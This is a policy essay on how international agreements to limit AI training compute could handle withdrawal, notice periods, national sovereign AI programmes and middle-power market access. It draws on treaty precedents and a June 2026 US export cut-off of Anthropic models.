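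The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The United States gave six months' notice on 2 February, left on 2 August, and sixteen days later tested a missile that the treaty had prohibited. The treaty had banned tests and production but not research, so American engineers could prepare in advance. If an AI agreement limited only training, a state could similarly build data centres and buy chips during its notice period.

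New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. President Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, although his government promised to stay within the limits. The treaty provided for withdrawal on three months' notice but not for suspension. The United States called the Russian decision legally invalid and withheld some of its own data in response. Each side still had a limit but knew less about whether the other was observing it. An AI agreement should therefore specify whether a state may suspend it and which inspections continue during a suspension.

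New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, and they had no replacement ready. Its end left no binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed executive orders to leave the WHO and the Paris Agreement. Each exit required a year's notice and took effect in January 2026. In July 2025 the State Department announced that the United States would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. The United States had already left UNESCO twice, in 1984 and 2018, and returned both times.

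A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 went much further, ordering departments to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. The list included the UN climate convention and the UN's scientific panel on climate change, but not the IAEA.

The WHO case shows the limits of conditions on leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved a right to withdraw with a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current financial year. The government gave the required notice but left with dues unpaid.

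Notice periods can nevertheless give voters time to intervene. Trump announced his first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but its rules barred any exit until November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. The United States rejoined under President Biden 107 days later. By 2025 the initial three-year ban on giving notice had ended, so the second withdrawal took only a year. A four-year bar on withdrawal would give an AI agreement the same protection from changes of government, but few states would accept it for a technology that changes this fast.

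### Does nationalism drive exit?

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas concluded in 2019 that nationalism had not been the main driver of withdrawals from intergovernmental organisations. They studied data on 493 organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, when other states had left, and when an organisation had fewer democratic members. The texts of these American withdrawals do seem to support a nationalist explanation, since they cite American interests and the State Department criticised UNESCO's agenda as globalist.

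Their results describe typical withdrawals before the recent American ones. The memorandum alone ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies, about a third as many exits as they had counted in seven decades, though some of those bodies would not meet their definition of an intergovernmental organisation. Because the American government is unusual, the pattern they found across many countries may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

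Nationalism is also hard to separate from a difference in preferences, because electing a nationalist government may create that difference. Still, nationalism alone cannot explain why the same president left the climate convention and stayed in the IAEA. Disagreement with the work of particular organisations explains this choice better. A state may also be more likely to leave when others do. About two weeks after Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the WHO, Argentina announced that it would leave too, although its president shared many of Trump's complaints and might have left anyway.

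A growing disagreement over how dangerous AI is would therefore be a stronger warning of withdrawal from an AI agreement than a president's nationalist speeches. If American and Chinese officials agreed to a limit because both feared losing control of AI, the agreement would be at risk once either side stopped believing in the danger.

### When should a limit on training end?

Finke asks how governments should decide that a limit on training compute is no longer necessary. He assumes China and the NATO members have signed an agreement setting such a limit, while some states with weaker AI industries have not. He distinguishes a termination condition, which ends the agreement, from a relaxation condition, which may only raise the limit. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he examined includes conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose.

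He judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. **Accuracy:** the condition reflects a real fall in the danger, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. **Preservation of sovereignty:** each state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI.
3. **Verifiability:** the parties can tell whether somebody has met the condition.
4. **Precedent:** earlier agreements have used something similar successfully.

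Finke puts sovereignty above verifiability because no state in his scenario can switch off another's chips. If a government feels trapped, little beyond damage to its reputation stops it from breaking the agreement. The ratings in the table are his qualitative judgements.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
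| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

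Several of these conditions are easy to manipulate. AI companies that expected a fixed limit to expire could spend its last year preparing larger training runs. Someone who wanted the limit to stay could deliberately cause an AI incident. If a global project needed a particular state's participation, that state could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

Progress in safety is the most relevant condition, but nobody yet knows how to measure it well enough. Finke describes tests in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a public challenge, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have raised its limit too soon.

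Finke therefore recommends an agreement that limits training for five years while a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption of society. The organisation would propose them, and the parties would have to agree. If the parties could not agree within five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Finke models the agreement on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, but would apply restrictions from the start, whereas the Convention's members committed to research before agreeing on restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

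This arrangement protects sovereignty well, since no organisation can change the limit without the members' consent. Its weak point is the deadline, because a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse an extension. Ranking verifiability third is risky here, because a vague condition would let every government claim that the evidence supported what it already wanted.

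A known end date also weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose, in the starting case of the earlier model, that the agreement has four months left and cheating takes four months to discover. At δ = 0.95, a government would keep the limit only if it saw at least a 23% chance that the agreement would otherwise continue indefinitely. If both governments were sure it would end, each would expect the other to cheat in the last four months, so neither could punish cheating in the months before. Negotiators could reduce this problem by making the limit continue unless the parties vote to end it, though states would give up some sovereignty. They could also still let individual states withdraw, so that none felt trapped.

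### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He imagines an outsider that was far behind but has now acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is just starting to build a data centre. The shortest planned construction time for a site of about a gigawatt is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in around four. Finke chooses the shorter figure because he thinks members should be free to exceed the limit by the time the outsider can start training. By his calculation, four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

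His scenario already assumes that the outsider has its chips, so a stockpile does not by itself defeat the four-month period. But the margin is very thin, because a member would have to detect the construction and give notice on the day it began. The table shows the longest notice period that would let the member start a larger run no later than the outsider, if the member already has the chips and buildings it needs.

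| Situation | Construction time | Time until a member gives notice | Longest safe notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke's scenario | 4 months | None | 4 months |
| The member reacts late | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Construction speeds up | 2 months | None | 2 months |
| Construction takes the planned time | 12 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| The outsider has a finished data centre with chips | None | None | None |

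A member with more computing power can start later without falling behind. If the outsider needs 100 days for a run and the member can do the same work in 50, the member gains about seven weeks in every row. This would nearly make up for a two-month delay in noticing, but not if construction also took only two months. The period is also useless against an outsider that has repurposed an existing data centre. Tracking chip sales would help more than shortening the notice, because members would learn of the danger before construction started.

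A short notice period poses a risk between the two main members, the United States and China. If the United States gave notice so that it could outrun China, China would want as much warning as possible, and a four-month notice period is shorter than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average. A single notice period therefore has to be short enough for members to respond to an outsider and long enough to protect them from each other. China would also need the right to leave on the same day as the United States. Otherwise, it would remain bound to any other members while it served its own notice.

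Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent because it let any party end it with two years' notice after a minimum term, as Japan did. A state with no lawful way out could also break the agreement, the danger that led Finke to rank sovereignty so highly.

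The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let members respond to outsiders without ending the agreement. If a country outside the limits built warships that threatened a member's security, that member could exceed its own limit by a stated amount after telling the others why. The others could then make proportionate increases. In an AI agreement, evidence that an outsider was preparing a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could allow every member to train up to that size, even if the normal limit was 10^25. Members could use such a clause within days while keeping the rest of the agreement, including inspections, in force. Withdrawal could then require a year's notice, mainly to warn the other members. The clause would need strict rules of evidence, however, because a government that wanted a larger model would have reason to exaggerate what an outsider was doing.

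## Bringing national AI programmes into an agreement

Many governments without a leading AI developer now pay for chips, data centres and models of their own. An agreement between the United States and China would eventually have to deal with these programmes, because a limit on training loses value if other countries train the same systems a few years later. Most of these governments started their programmes because they feared losing access to foreign technology. An agreement that eased this fear could give them a reason to join.

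### What the programmes build

Singh and Sengupta divide sovereign AI into control of data, computing, models and norms, and a country can have one without the others.

Governments often start with data, requiring companies to store it within the country. This gives them only weak control, because a foreign company may still run the computers and use the data on them. A government has more control if it can decide who collects and processes the data. Yew and colleagues describe how South Korea's data protection authority tried to enforce such control when it investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad.

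Computing means chips, servers and cloud services. A national data centre protects a country against the loss of rented cloud services, but it still runs on imported chips.

A government can train its own model or adapt a published one, and either can be useful without being a frontier model. Yew and colleagues mention Singapore's SEA-LION, whose promoters say it handles Indonesian languages better than the leading companies' models do. After launch, updates and links to outside services may make a national model dependent on foreign suppliers again.

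Norms are the languages a model has to support and the values and legal standards it has to meet. A country can regulate models it cannot build, as the EU does.

Singh and Sengupta assume that control over models depends partly on data capacity multiplied by computing capacity, each scored from 0 to 1. A country that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25 from this term, while one that scores 0.9 on computing and 0.1 on data gets only 0.09. Nobody has measured this relationship, but it would explain why some countries buy many chips and gain little independence.

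Companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, data centres and models to governments. Yew and colleagues compare these sales to twentieth-century oil concessions, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights in countries that were formally sovereign. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies are selling a product, whereas the oil companies wanted a local resource. But in both cases a foreign company can control the technology behind a project that carries the host government's name.

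### Five programmes compared

The table gives announced figures, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Except for India's, the chip numbers are plans.

| Programme | Money | Chips | Main supplier | Could it train a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | About $1.14 billion over five years | About 38,000, shared among many users | Nvidia, through private cloud companies | Not soon |
| EU | €20 billion fund for up to five very large sites | About 100,000 per site | Mostly Nvidia so far | Possibly, if the sites open and one developer can use a whole site |
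| United Arab Emirates | No single public budget, with much of the money from state-linked companies | Up to 500,000 a year under a preliminary plan, mostly for American companies | Nvidia | Perhaps, but only with American licences |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won for AI in 2026 | More than 260,000, of which about 50,000 for the government | Nvidia | Perhaps, if companies pool their chips |
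| Canada | C$2 billion over five years | No overall target | Mostly Nvidia | No |

India's whole five-year budget would pay for about eight days of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026. India's supply of chips is also small by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At the chip speed assumed earlier, India's 38,000 chips would need about 380 days for such a run, even if nobody used them for anything else. A European site with 100,000 chips would need about 145 days, or less with newer chips, but Grok 4 is no longer at the frontier.

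The EU has the largest ambitions. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a European Commission package that aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission has not confirmed who will pay, and only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement. The package's two main laws face 18 to 24 months of negotiation, according to DigiconAsia.

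Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China at every stage of AI production. It advises middle powers to keep enough capacity and choice to bargain with suppliers, which is a more realistic aim for most of these programmes than building a frontier model.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either version, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all users, including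 Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order's legal grounds as a law on emerging technologies and a regulation against diversion to foreign military intelligence, and describes both uses as novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend controls to remote access. An American customer with employees in Canada sued. But the order took effect immediately, so these legal doubts did not keep foreign users connected.

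Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws, though it had an interest in playing down the problem. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that the controls "are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reports that Anthropic first had to accept security conditions. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them.

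The cut-off lasted 19 days and may have been a response to a real security concern, but it showed that one government could remove a service from every other country within hours. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but this did not protect British users. Nolan quotes the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the episode as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

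European officials responded with calls for cooperation as well as independence. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful models, according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). The Commission had published its sovereignty package nine days before the order, so the cut-off strengthened an existing policy.

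Singh and Sengupta's model shows why a short interruption to a foreign AI service can have a lasting effect. A government chooses a level of openness to foreign AI between 0 (isolated) and 1 (fully connected), increasing it until the added risk outweighs the added benefit. If the benefit of openness O is 0.5 × ln(1 + 4O) and the risk is rO, where r is the danger the government sees in dependence, the best level of openness is 0.5/r − 0.25. At r = 0.5, this is 0.75. If a cut-off persuades the government that r is 0.8, the best level falls to about 0.38, even after the service has returned.

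### American exports as a route to sovereignty

The United States instead encourages these governments to build on American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the American AI Exports Program as a way for countries to use the best systems and keep sensitive data within their borders. This matches Kratsios's definition of sovereignty as owning and using the best technology. The Commerce Department would also add a partner country's leading AI companies to the packages it offers there.

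A package contains everything from chips and data storage to models, security and applications. Groups of companies led by American industry assemble the packages. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technology. Industry had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that they won government support, not contracts. The support includes priority for export licences and federal financing, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*.

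A buyer could gain a data centre on its own soil, work for local companies and control of its data, but not control over future chips or over an American model that it reaches through the developer's servers. The Commerce Department released its new chip rule on the day it announced the 33 groups. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to countries such as Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying users headquartered in the United States. An American company's data centre in Brazil could therefore receive chips without the licence that a Brazilian government data centre would need. The department may add more countries to the list later, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

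How much the programme will change is also uncertain. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) want the government to use the programme for economic statecraft and warn against approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

The United States could write safety rules into its AI export packages. American exporters could require every buyer to register its chips and report large training runs, which would spread common rules without an international agency. Washington might accept this more easily than a treaty, but buyers would have less reason to accept it unless American companies had to follow the same rules at home.

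### More parties, but the same chips

National programmes could make an agreement harder to reach by increasing the number of states that have to sign it. That number depends on where negotiators set the limit on training compute. India's chips could not produce a frontier model in any reasonable time, but used together they could exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP in about eight days. All five programmes would probably matter under a limit that low. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs could begin with the United States and China.

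That smaller agreement would not be enough for long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take about 5.6 × 10^25 two years later. India's chips could then finish the run in 42 days instead of 380. This assumes that Indian engineers know the better methods, which leading companies try to keep secret.

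In Persuasion, Miotti takes the opposite view in arguing for his proposed ban. He says common rules could reach these programmes because they all buy from the same few companies. Besides TSMC, the supply chain depends on the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and on Nvidia, which designs most of them. A few governments could require registration as a condition of sale, so inspectors would not have to search the world for chips.

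I find this convincing for the next few years, with two reservations. Chips keep working after delivery, so conditions would have to be in the sales contract. Relying on a supplier also gives the supplier's government influence over a programme, and that government may have aims other than safety. If the United States used the same controls to win trade disputes or favour its own companies, other countries would have more reason to buy Chinese chips, and the advantage would shrink. Registration is likely to last longer if the seller's country also accepts it.

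### Access in return for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive commitments in return. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and states that can share equipment and knowledge promise to help. Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

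Under one possible agreement, a state would register its chips and forbid training above a limit. In return, it would receive frontier models, chips for permitted work, and help with evaluation. Countries like Canada would gain most, because they are unlikely to build a frontier model anyway. The leading states would face fewer new competitors and keep their customers.

The United States might refuse to guarantee access, because doing so would restrict its export policy, and an order like the one of June 2026 could put it in breach. Chatham House describes alignment with a superpower as a bet that it will stay willing and able to provide access, and recommends written guarantees that specify when either side may suspend them. For example, a supplier could stop a service immediately in an emergency, but would have to show its partners the evidence within three days and restore access after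 fourteen days unless a joint technical panel agreed the danger continued.

India might refuse for a different reason. The NPT recognises only states that tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and India has always rejected this as discriminatory. It tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008, after American lobbying, the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell to India even though it had never joined the treaty. India thus obtained much of the access to civilian nuclear technology that Article IV promises, without having to forgo nuclear weapons as most members do.

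An AI bargain could fail in the same ways. States would resent a permanent list of privileged countries, especially if those countries kept training larger models. Access could help a state copy the technology, as American agencies say Chinese developers have done through distillation. If suppliers rewarded a powerful outsider, members would wonder why they had accepted limits. Negotiators could reduce the resentment by applying one training limit to everyone, including the countries now leading in AI, but Washington and Beijing have so far avoided such a limit.

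Some middle powers can demand more than a promise from the United States. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* discusses an exchange in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps supplying frontier AI. The allies might fear that the United States would back out once it no longer needed them. Forethought therefore considers "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres, as an idea for a much later stage. A kill switch would be extremely dangerous, and few allies would dare to use it. Slowing deliveries of Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips would be a more believable response, though this would also hurt the companies that make them.

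### Shared laboratories and computing

Governments that cannot afford a frontier model could build one together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, Nolan reports. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes an allied frontier project, costing about $500 billion, as a last resort if the United States restricts access. That is slightly more than the EU hopes to attract for all its digital technology over ten years.

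CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the usual model for such a project. Twelve states founded it in 1954 to build equipment that none of them could easily afford alone. But its convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public. A frontier AI laboratory could not safely publish everything, and its members' armed forces would want its AI models.

Nuclear fuel is a closer comparison. In the 1970s Iran lent about $1 billion to Eurodif, a French-led company that enriched uranium, and acquired an indirect 10% share. Iran cancelled its contract after the 1979 revolution, later asked for uranium again, and never received any. A share in a joint AI data centre would give a country just as little if the host could switch off its connection. Members could spread the machines over several countries, or let each keep a copy of the finished model. But every copy would make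 theft easier. A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of the British, Dutch and German enrichment company Urenco, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

The middle-sized members would gain most from a joint laboratory, but France might prefer to support Mistral, its own leading developer, and the United States could refuse to license the chips. The project would only add another developer unless members gave up their separate national programmes. If they did, one laboratory could sign an agreement on frontier AI for many states, and a staff drawn from many countries would find it hard to hide a prohibited training run.

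Smaller joint projects have better prospects. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, advise middle powers to choose problems for which good data and technology already exist and each participant would gain more from cooperating than it puts in. LaForge and Orr suggest shared facilities for testing models, according to PYMNTS. These would cost far less than a frontier laboratory and help governments judge the models they buy.

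### Safety tests as a condition of market access

LaForge and Orr's main proposal is for middle powers to make access to their markets conditional on tests and audits, which would not require US permission. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. The EU already does something similar on its own. Its AI Act normally requires companies that offer a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to evaluate it and reduce serious risks.

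Customers would gain safer products, and governments would gain evidence about models built elsewhere. Companies could also gain if one recognised test replaced separate tests in each country. But a company can also withhold its models from a market, as Meta did with some of its models in the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

Suppose testing and delay would cost a company $2 billion a year, and the coalition's customers bring it $6 billion in profit. The company would accept the tests, and would still accept them if members accounting for half of that profit left, but not if only $1.5 billion remained. Each government would also be tempted to leave, because its businesses could then get new models sooner. Washington could add to the temptation with tariffs or offers of chips. Nolan cites the economist Cristina Caffarra, who argues that the Commission had already weakened its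 rules on buying European technology under American pressure.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, considers it unrealistic to pursue such leverage and thinks safety advocates in these countries should work on using AI well. He accepts that entry conditions differ in law from rules on development, but argues that in practice companies can't feasibly build a separate product for each market. The American government could therefore see the tests as foreign control of its developers, which is the outside authority it rejects.

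Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, urge middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Doing so could strengthen the coalition, because their markets would become more valuable to the companies. It could also weaken the coalition, because a boycott would be more painful for their own hospitals and businesses, as the June cut-off showed on a small scale.

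Even a firm coalition's tests would miss models that companies use only internally, and its border rules would do little about open-weight models. Middle powers would do best to start with a modest common test that companies can pass quickly, and to agree beforehand that none of them will admit a model without it. LaForge and Orr want them to bring a shared agenda to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, which leaves about six months to find out how many are willing.
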